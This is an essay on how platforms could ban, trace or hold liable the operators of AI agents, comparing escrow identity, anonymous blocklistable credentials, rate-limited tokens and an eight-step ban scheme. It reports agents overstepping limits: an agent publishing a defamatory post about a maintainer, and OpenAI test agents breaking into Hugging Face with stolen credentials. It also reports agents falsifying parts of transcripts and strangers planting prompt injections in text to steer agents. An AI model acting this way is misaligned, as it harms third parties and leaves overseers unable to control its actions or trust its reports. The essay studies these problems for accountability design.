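The ministry knows names and the Center knows agents, but neither knows both. A thief would have to break into both to link an agent to a name, and a thief who broke into a shop or forum would get only pseudonyms. This is an improvement on the Korean arrangement, in which the websites themselves held the identities.

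The weak point, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that both agencies belong to one state, and nothing technical stops that state from compelling them to trace someone without good cause. The person traced is not told. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to see how often the authorities trace people. A scheme that mathematically required, say, any three of five independent parties to cooperate would resist abuse better, as He and colleagues concede, though the state would probably appoint the parties.

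They also offer a test for when escrow is suitable. It is a good choice for operators who mainly need protection from companies, but a bad one for those who mainly need protection from the state. Nobody should deploy it where courts cannot restrain the authority that does the tracing. He and colleagues apply the test to China but leave the conclusion to lawyers. I would not advise a Chinese dissident to rely on the system.

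People who want to escape responsibility can also pay someone else to register, or trick them into it. Even a trace that works correctly will then lead to the wrong person. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, because earlier real-name systems produced one.

Escrow is also less useful for exclusion than for tracing. A service can refuse an agent's identifier, but the person behind it can link a new agent without another identity check. All of a person's agents share one reference number, so the Center could revoke them together. Private platforms never see that number, so they would depend on a government body to enforce a ban on the person. Victims also depend on the government, since only a legal authority can start a trace.

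### Proving that you are not on the list

In 2007, Patrick Tsang and three colleagues showed how to ban a person whom no one can recognise, using what they called blacklistable anonymous credentials.

An issuer checks the operator once and certifies a secret number *x*, which stays on the operator's own machine and which the issuer never sees. On each visit to a site, the operator's software takes a fresh public number *h* and leaves a ticket made of *h* and

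*t* = *h*ˣ

The arithmetic is chosen so that nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *h* and *t*. Two tickets from the same operator look unrelated, so the site can't tell a returning visitor from a new one. If a visit goes badly, the site puts the ticket from that visit on a public list.

The next time the operator arrives, their software must deal with every ticket on the list. For each one, it picks a random number *r*, which it keeps secret, and sends

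*c* = (*h*ˣ ÷ *t*)ʳ

If the ticket is the operator's own, then *h*ˣ equals *t*, so the fraction is 1 and *c* is 1 whatever *r* is. If the ticket is someone else's, *c* is a random-looking number other than 1, which reveals nothing about *x*.

In this small example, each result is the remainder after dividing by 23. A banned operator with *x* = 3 left the ticket *h* = 2, *t* = 8. When this operator returns, 2³ ÷ 8 is 1, so the software can only produce 1. An innocent operator with *x* = 5 gets 9 ÷ 8, which is 4 in this arithmetic because 4 × 8 = 32 leaves 9. With *r* = 6, the software sends 2, and the site lets the operator in.

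Someone could cheat by putting a false *x* into the formula, so the software adds a zero-knowledge proof that *c* comes from the same *x* that the issuer certified. The proof convinces the site that this is true without revealing anything else.

The site never learns who it has banned, but the banned operator learns of the ban because their software detects its own ticket on the list. That is better notice than L received from Worldpay, and the operator could appeal by quoting the ticket instead of giving a name.

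The original scheme is slow because the software must produce a proof for every ban on the list at each visit. In 2022 Michael Rosenberg, Mary Maller and Ian Miers published SNARKBlock, in which the site's checking work grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so doubling the list adds one small step. SNARKBlock also lets a site combine other sites' lists with its own and choose which issuers to trust. In theory, this allows network-wide exclusion without names, but no large platform is known to run it.

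Platforms could still abuse such a system by adding people they dislike to the exclusion list. A site that can't see a visitor's history can't tell a first offence from a tenth, so it would have to base each penalty on how serious that one offence was.

### Tokens that only count

Privacy Pass gives a site even less information. Cloudflare began supporting it in 2017 so that people using the anonymity network Tor would have to solve fewer puzzles to open a page, and the IETF later made it a standard. A user passes a check once and receives a supply of tokens, each good for one visit. The site can tell that a token is genuine, but even the issuer can't tell whose it was.

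One method the standard uses is a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it cannot see. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair 3 and 33 and its private key is 7, though real keys are hundreds of digits long. Every result below is the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The user's software makes a token that corresponds to the number 2. It picks a secret number, 5, and hides the token by computing 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves 19.
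2. The issuer checks that the user is entitled to a token and signs 19 by raising it to the power 7, which leaves 13.
3. The software removes the secret number by finding what must be multiplied by 5 to leave 13. The answer is 29, which is the signature on 2.
4. The site receives 2 and 29. It computes 29³, which leaves 2, so the signature is good. It records the token so that nobody can spend it again.

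The issuer saw 19 and 13, and the site saw 2 and 29. Any other token could have produced the same 19 with a different secret number, so the issuer and the site cannot match their records even if they compare them.

Rescorla and Barnes adapt this idea to agents in Anonymous Bot Authentication, the IETF draft of July 2026. An agent's operator first registers with an "anchor", which applies a published test. The anchor might check that a company exists, or charge $100. It then issues a signed endorsement that the agent can use at any number of sites.

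At a new site, the agent's software proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid endorsement. The proof includes a number calculated from the endorsement, the site's name and the current time window. The number stays the same throughout that window, so the site can detect if an endorsement is used twice. It differs from site to site, so two sites can't use it to identify shared visitors. The site then issues a credential good for a fixed number of requests, say 1,000, after which the agent has to wait.

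This addresses much of the publishers' complaint about overloaded servers. A crawler that wants 10,000 requests per window would need ten endorsements, which would cost $1,000 if the anchor charged $100 each. But Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that an operator can collect more endorsements if registration is cheap. Their draft is at an early stage, and they warn that it has not had much security analysis.

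The design deliberately rules out bans. Sites can't keep lists of agents to admit or refuse, or audit what any one agent has done. Rescorla and Barnes argue that anonymous authentication is incompatible with controls that rely on knowing the abuser's identity. That is true of their scheme, but Tsang and his colleagues had shown that a ban doesn't have to rely on identity.

A site can still refuse everyone a particular anchor has endorsed, but this punishes honest operators for someone else's conduct. An anchor can refuse a client, but sites have no way to tell the anchor which client misbehaved.

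Counting requests also misses the kind of harm that Shambaugh suffered, because a single defamatory blog post falls well within the limit.

### The four designs side by side

| | Pseudonym with deposit | Escrow (China's version) | Blocklistable credential | Rate-limited token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a platform ban an operator? | Yes | It can refuse one agent, but not the person's next one | Yes, by listing a visit | No, it can only limit use or refuse a whole anchor |
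| Do bans carry across platforms? | Yes, if the pseudonym is the same everywhere | Only if the State Information Center revokes all the person's agents | Yes, if platforms accept each other's lists | No |
| Can a victim learn a name? | No, but the deposit may pay them something | No, but a legal authority can | No | No |
| Who could abuse it? | Platforms that pool histories, or whoever rules on deposits | A state that compels both agencies | Platforms that list people they dislike | Anchors that refuse people unfairly |
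| What does it cost to run? | Holding money and settling disputes | Two national agencies and identity checks | An issuer's checks, and computing that grows with the list | An anchor's checks, and little computing per request |

### What still needs a name

If matplotlib had required a blocklistable credential, every project that used its blocklist could have refused the Rathbun operator under any new account name without learning who the operator was.

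Shambaugh still could not have sued. A deposit could have paid him only up to its size, and $1,700 is little compensation for a lost job or an emptied bank account. For larger sums, someone who can be found has to be liable. This could be a voucher that agrees to pay the victim and then recovers the money privately from its client, so compensation doesn't always require the operator's name to be public. Prosecution, however, requires the authorities to find the operator.

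The anonymous schemes also depend on somebody who knows the operator. In Tsang's design, a ban lasts only as long as the operator can't get a second secret number, so the issuer has to recognise people, from a passport, a company register or a face scan, and refuse to issue them another. The issuer is the intermediary that Friedman and Resnick recommended. The schemes still need it, but their cryptography prevents it from seeing where its clients go afterwards.

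If each ticket showed which issuer had certified its holder, platforms could compare issuers' records, as they could compare vouchers'. Rescorla and Barnes suggest that agents could hide which of several equivalent anchors had endorsed them. This would protect the clients of a small anchor, who are easy to single out, but it would also prevent platforms from comparing records.

Even a perfectly discreet issuer holds a list of people who run agents. A government that forbids unlicensed agents could demand that list and wouldn't need to know what anyone on it had done. People living under such a government would want an issuer in another country, but foreign issuers often find their documents the hardest to check.

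Anonymous credentials wouldn't have helped The Markup either. They hide which agent is calling but still reveal that it is an agent, and The Markup needed Amazon to believe it was serving an ordinary shopper. A site that wants to know which visitors are automated and a journalist who wants to see what the public sees can't both get what they want. The least harmful compromise is probably to ask for credentials when an agent posts, buys or submits something, and to let visitors without credentials read public pages as long as the site's servers can handle the traffic.

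## How would network-wide exclusion of agent operators work, and whom would it miss?

If platforms adopt that compromise and ask for credentials only when an agent posts, buys or submits something, they still have to decide who may accuse an operator, who judges the accusation and how long a ban lasts. Nobody has published a complete scheme for this. The hypothetical scheme below combines parts of the older systems, and a real network would have to test its figures.

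### A scheme in eight steps

1. **Admission.** A voucher checks who the operator is, searches the shared ban list and signs a credential for one public key. The credential lasts 30 days, and software renews it. The operator uses the same key everywhere under a pseudonym, and only the voucher keeps the name. The precedent is card payments, where an acquirer must search MATCH before it signs a merchant.
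2. **A signature on each action.** The operator's software signs every post, purchase or submission, including its text, which Web Bot Auth allows but doesn't require.
3. **A report.** The platform where the harm happened sends in the signed messages, the date and the rule they broke. It can ban the operator from its own site without waiting for anybody, as mail servers and fediverse administrators do.
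4. **A finding.** A reviewer who works for neither side decides within 14 days whether the evidence supports the report. FidoNet's coordinators did this job in disputes between sysops. MATCH has no such reviewer, and one acquirer listed a merchant for a fraud that never happened.
5. **A listing.** The entry gives the key, the conduct, the kind of activity it covers and an end date, which is 180 days away for a first offence. An operator whose agent flooded forums could still use one to buy train tickets. The term comes from the PopSolutions draft, and Usenet's partial death penalty, which covered only some newsgroups, is a precedent for limiting the scope.
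6. **Notice.** The keeper of the list sends the entry, with its reason, to every platform and voucher in the network, and to the operator through the voucher. Each platform then decides for itself whether to refuse the operator, as Lantern's members do.
7. **An appeal.** A different reviewer hears it within 30 days. The operator signs the appeal with the listed key and need not give a name. If the appeal succeeds, the keeper sends a correction to everyone who received the entry. FidoNet offered several levels of appeal, whereas Mastercard and the browser makers offer no independent one.
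8. **A penalty for the voucher.** The voucher forfeits part of a deposit for each client who ends up on the list. If there are too many, platforms refuse its new credentials and let the old ones run out, as Google now does with most failing certificate authorities.

An operator who loses one voucher can apply to another, so vouchers have to recognise each other's banned clients. Platforms would see only keys, but the list's keeper would need the name or passport number behind each entry, and vouchers would have to send it applicants' details to compare. Storing cryptographic fingerprints of the passport numbers would add little protection, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a thief could compute the fingerprint of every one. The keeper should therefore hold data only on people currently on the list, and delete it on the day an entry ends.

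The reviewer is the most expensive part of the scheme, but greatly reduces the number of innocent operators banned. In the earlier example of ten platforms, banning operators after a single listing caught all 1,000 abusive ones but also 1,962 innocent ones. Suppose a reviewer rejects nine in ten reports against innocent operators and mistakenly rejects one in 20 reports against abusive ones. The network still bans practically all the abusive operators, but only about 198 innocent ones. Requiring two independent listings reduced that number to 18 in the example, but missed anyone who attacked one site and left, whereas a reviewer can act on a single report.

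Platforms also need to decide how many listings are too many in the last step. With 2,000 clients, the careful voucher in the earlier example expected 3 listings and the careless one 12. If platforms act at 8 listings, they catch the careless voucher about 91 per cent of the time and punish the careful one by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Small vouchers' records contain too little data for this test, so platforms would have to rely on those vouchers' deposits alone.

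### MJ Rathbun under the scheme

GitHub hosted both the code request and the blog, so in the real case it could have applied the scheme to both by itself.

The operator would first have needed a voucher. They stayed anonymous even after coming forward, so they might have given up at this point, or told a voucher their name in confidence. If they had found a voucher, the agent would have sent its code, Shambaugh would have closed the request, and the agent would have published its post and linked to it in a comment. The post and the comment would both have carried the operator's signature.

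Shambaugh reports them, and GitHub suspends the account that day. The post appeared eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, so the suspension could have prevented most of the remaining 51 hours, and the days of activity after that. Meanwhile, the voucher sends the operator a message.

The reviewer then has to decide whether the post was an offence. It presented invented details about a named person as fact, which should be enough. But about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, so some reviewers might have hesitated. A clearer rule would help, such as requiring operators to answer a message from their voucher within 48 hours. A reviewer can check whether an operator replied without deciding what counts as defamation. If the operator replied and took the post down, a short listing or none would do. If not, other projects that used the list could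 refuse the key for 180 days.

Suppose the agent had kept its blog with a company outside the network. The post would carry no signature, and GitHub would have only the comment in which the agent announced its response and linked to it. That comment is good evidence, but GitHub would have none if the agent had published the post without mentioning it. Even with the evidence, a listing would block access only to the code projects. The post would stay online, the agent could write more, and Shambaugh would still have to ask the blog host for help.

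If the blog host were the only platform taking part, it could remove the post and report the operator. But GitHub would still accept the agent's code, and the agent could post its next attack in a GitHub comment.

Neither version undoes the damage to Shambaugh or gives him a name to sue.

### Agents that pass for people

An operator can avoid the scheme by never disclosing that an agent is involved. GitHub requires a human to create every account. It also allows "machine accounts" for automated work and holds their owners "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". But it requires only a valid email address from those owners, plus a real name if they pay or sign up for a company. GitHub also limits each person to one free machine account, but an email address is weak evidence of whether two accounts belong to the same person.

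When an operator runs a downloaded model at home, no AI company can watch the traffic or cut off the service. Shambaugh pointed out that the large labs' safeguards don't reach models on personal computers. If the agent also uses an ordinary account and posts at a human pace, it looks like a person to the platform.

Software that detects disguised agents can flag more people than agents when agents are rare. Suppose a site has 100,000 human users and 1,000 disguised agents, and its detector catches 80 per cent of the agents and mistakes 1 per cent of the people for machines. It flags 800 agents and 1,000 people. Banning everyone it flags would be indefensible, but asking them for a vouch might be defensible.

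The alternative is to ask every newcomer, human or not, for a vouch. Ghostty does this for code contributions, and it works because its maintainers can read a short note from each newcomer. A site with millions of users couldn't do that. If it paid outside vouchers to do the checks, the system would resemble South Korea's real-name rule, except that the records would be held somewhere else.

Honest operators also need a reason to sign, since signing makes them easier to ban. Platforms would have to offer signed agents benefits, such as higher request limits, and restrict what unsigned newcomers can do.

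### Borrowed names, stolen keys and planted text

Someone who has no use for AI agents loses nothing by being banned, so they could take out a credential in their own name and rent it to an excluded operator, perhaps for $200. In the earlier model, exclusion began to deter the example operator only when a new identity cost more than about $1,670. The network could also ban the lender, as FidoNet might have done to a sysop who sheltered a banned friend, but that deters only lenders who value their own access. Vouchers can make renting harder, for example by asking applicants for a face scan at each renewal, but that burdens everybody.

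An operator can also hide behind a front company. Ian Carroll's Stripe, Inc showed how easily one person can register a company with a misleading name. A voucher should therefore record the people who control a company, just as a MATCH search covers up to five owners. An operator who pays someone to act as director is again using another person's name.

A thief can also take a working key from an honest operator. The signatures on the thief's messages are all valid, so a reviewer who relied on them would rule against the operator. Credentials that expire after 30 days limit the harm, and so would a rule that operators don't answer for anything signed after they report a theft, though they would have to notice the theft first.

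Planted text causes the same mistake without any theft. An agent built on a language model reads web pages, emails and comments, and often can't tell its operator's instructions from those a stranger has left in the text. Security researchers call planting such instructions prompt injection. If somebody hides a sentence in a bug report telling any agent that reads it to send a complaint to 400 projects, an agent that obeys will sign every message. Projects that report the messages will then have valid signatures as evidence against an operator who never asked for them to be sent.

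People already try this. Commenters under Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's activity reported many prompt injection attempts against it, along with strings meant to make Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue. A competitor could do the same to get an operator banned. The attempt would take a few minutes, and if it worked, the operator in the example would lose access worth $6,000.

The reviewer could let operators clear themselves by providing a record of what the agent had read. The record has to come from software that the agent can't alter, because agents can falsify records. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

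An operator whose agent obeyed a stranger bears some responsibility. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop suggested narrow permissions, a budget for each run and human approval for actions with large effects. A reviewer could ask which of these safeguards the operator had used. An operator who had used them might be suspended only until they fix the fault, while one who had let the agent act without limits would get an ordinary listing.

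### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. The company had told the police but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and that they switched to a model they could run themselves after safety filters blocked them from using the leading commercial models. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without this analysis.

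Exclusion would have done almost nothing here, because a ban list only blocks those who ask for access. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet, so no platform had admitted them and no voucher had approved them. According to OpenAI, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw.

Once the operator was known, Hugging Face and other platforms could still have refused to deal with OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

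Refusing a large operator is expensive. Suppose a shop earns $2 million a year from purchases that agents make, and 30 per cent of that comes through one AI company. Banning the company would cost the shop $600,000 a year. If the shop expects a 5 per cent chance of an incident that would cost it $1 million, its expected loss from keeping the company is only $50,000. The shop will keep the company, probably even after an incident. After a similar incident, it would quickly ban a hobbyist whose agent buys $20 worth of goods a year.

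Browser makers phased out trust in Symantec's certificates over about 18 months, but its customers could buy certificates elsewhere. Platforms could also exclude an AI company gradually, starting by refusing only its new customers. That threat would be credible as long as several AI companies offer comparable agents. Excluding only OpenAI's test systems, however, would punish nobody, because those systems were never supposed to contact outsiders.

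OpenAI did accept outside investigators. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to the company for six days. They found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts, but it chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

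METR stands by its conclusions and reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the text. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting choices. The reviewer in a ban scheme therefore shouldn't depend on the accused for access. The Decoder reports that soon after OpenAI's announcement, and weeks before METR published its own report, METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the investigations.

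On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 publicly. He wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the return of any money they obtained improperly, and any profits from the practices.

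If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $3.5 million. Courts may count differently, but by this count the profits and the court orders matter more than the penalties. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it works. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

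Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) warn in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that when actions pass through chains of agents and powerful companies, "attribution may survive technically while accountability disappears in practice". The Hugging Face case illustrates this risk. Attribution took five days, but accountability was still in its early stages more than four months later, and had reached that point only because a state took it up.

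### Why would platforms join, and who would pay?

A platform that has banned an operator has solved its own problem. Assembling a report might take an employee an hour, worth $50, and all the benefit goes to other platforms. If every platform reasons this way, the list stays empty. Mastercard penalizes failure to report, which encourages too many reports. The network could instead pay $50 for each report that a reviewer upholds and nothing for the others, which would reward platforms for choosing their cases well.

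Reviewers also need to be paid. In the ten-platform example, each platform reports 798 operators, so reviewers receive 7,980 reports. If each report takes two hours and costs $100 to review, the total is $798,000, or about $8 for each of the 100,000 operators. Vouchers could add that to their fees. The actual cost might be lower, because reviewers could skip further reports on operators already on the list, though appeals would add to it.

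Open-source projects with too much generated code to read have the best reason to join first, but they are also the least able to pay. A large platform loses business if it turns away unvouched agents while its competitors admit them. Liability law could change that incentive. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop expected platforms to demand strict proof of identity and detailed records if platforms are liable for agents, and customers to adopt agents cautiously if customers are liable instead.

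Companies could misuse the scheme against their rivals. GitHub offers its own AI coding assistant, Copilot, so a start-up that sells coding agents may have to send its product's work through a competitor. GitHub could ban the start-up and report it to the network. The network could protect the start-up on other sites by requiring reviewers who work for no competitor to decide on each report before it takes effect elsewhere. These safeguards would not stop GitHub's own ban, which could ruin the company even if no shared list existed. The start-up would need to use competition law to fight that ban.

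The ordinary burdens of the system also fall more heavily on new companies. An established firm with thousands of customers can survive 14 days of suspicion on one platform, and vouchers will compete to sign it. A newcomer has no record, pays a higher fee and may find that every accepted voucher belongs to a company it hopes to compete with. Platforms should therefore accept at least a few vouchers that don't sell agents themselves.

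### Liability, registration and insurance

Courts can take money from an operator of any size and order it to change, while exclusion can do neither. In *You Can't Outsource Accountability to a Bot*, Chibana, a programmer who argued with the MJ Rathbun agent on the agent's blog, calls for the law to hold anyone who deploys an autonomous system liable if it defames somebody. Chibana also wants platforms to mark agents' accounts and communities to treat deploying an agent as acting oneself, because none of these three measures is enough alone.

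Negligence law normally asks whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, and some participants in the Washington workshop doubted that this would work for agents that make many of their own decisions. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state nonetheless calls the attack in the Hugging Face case "entirely foreseeable", given what it describes as poor security. If the court agrees, operators will find it harder to argue in later cases that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. But part of the case rests on public promises that OpenAI allegedly broke. Hobbyists make no such promises, and victims can't sue those who stay hidden.

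Compulsory registration would make hiding an offence in itself, so it could reach operators who never volunteer for a voucher. Members of Congress put forward several versions in 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when its term ends in January:

- The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make AI crawlers disclose their identity and purpose to the websites they visit, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). A disguised crawler is the clearest case of a visitor that a ban list can't catch.
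- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which relies on certification, would also set up a federal registry of trusted agents. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Warner wants agents to act like fiduciaries, meaning advisers who must put their client's interests first. This protects people from their own agents. It would have done little for Shambaugh, since an agent that attacks a stranger to get its code accepted may be perfectly loyal.
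- The Stop Rogue AI Act would create national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks, as IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes. That is where the Hugging Face attack began, and no platform's ban reaches inside the operator's own machines.

Registration also misses some operators, because an American registry can't compel a hobbyist in another country to register. A platform can refuse that person wherever they live.

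Insurance is better than a ban or a lawsuit at compensating victims, because the insurer would pay even if the operator had no money. Suppose the law or the platforms required every operator to carry insurance. If 0.5 per cent of operators caused harm each year and the average claim were $10,000, the annual premium would be about $50 before the insurer's costs. Insurers would have reason to ask what permissions an agent has and whether a human reviews its actions, and to charge careless operators more.

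Insurers usually refuse to pay for harm that a customer intended, however, and an operator who hides from vouchers won't buy a policy either. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a fund that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund, paid for by agent operators, could have compensated Shambaugh without anybody finding out who ran MJ Rathbun. Honest operators would pay for the harm done by dishonest ones, and the fund would need a way to tell real victims from people who had set an agent on themselves.
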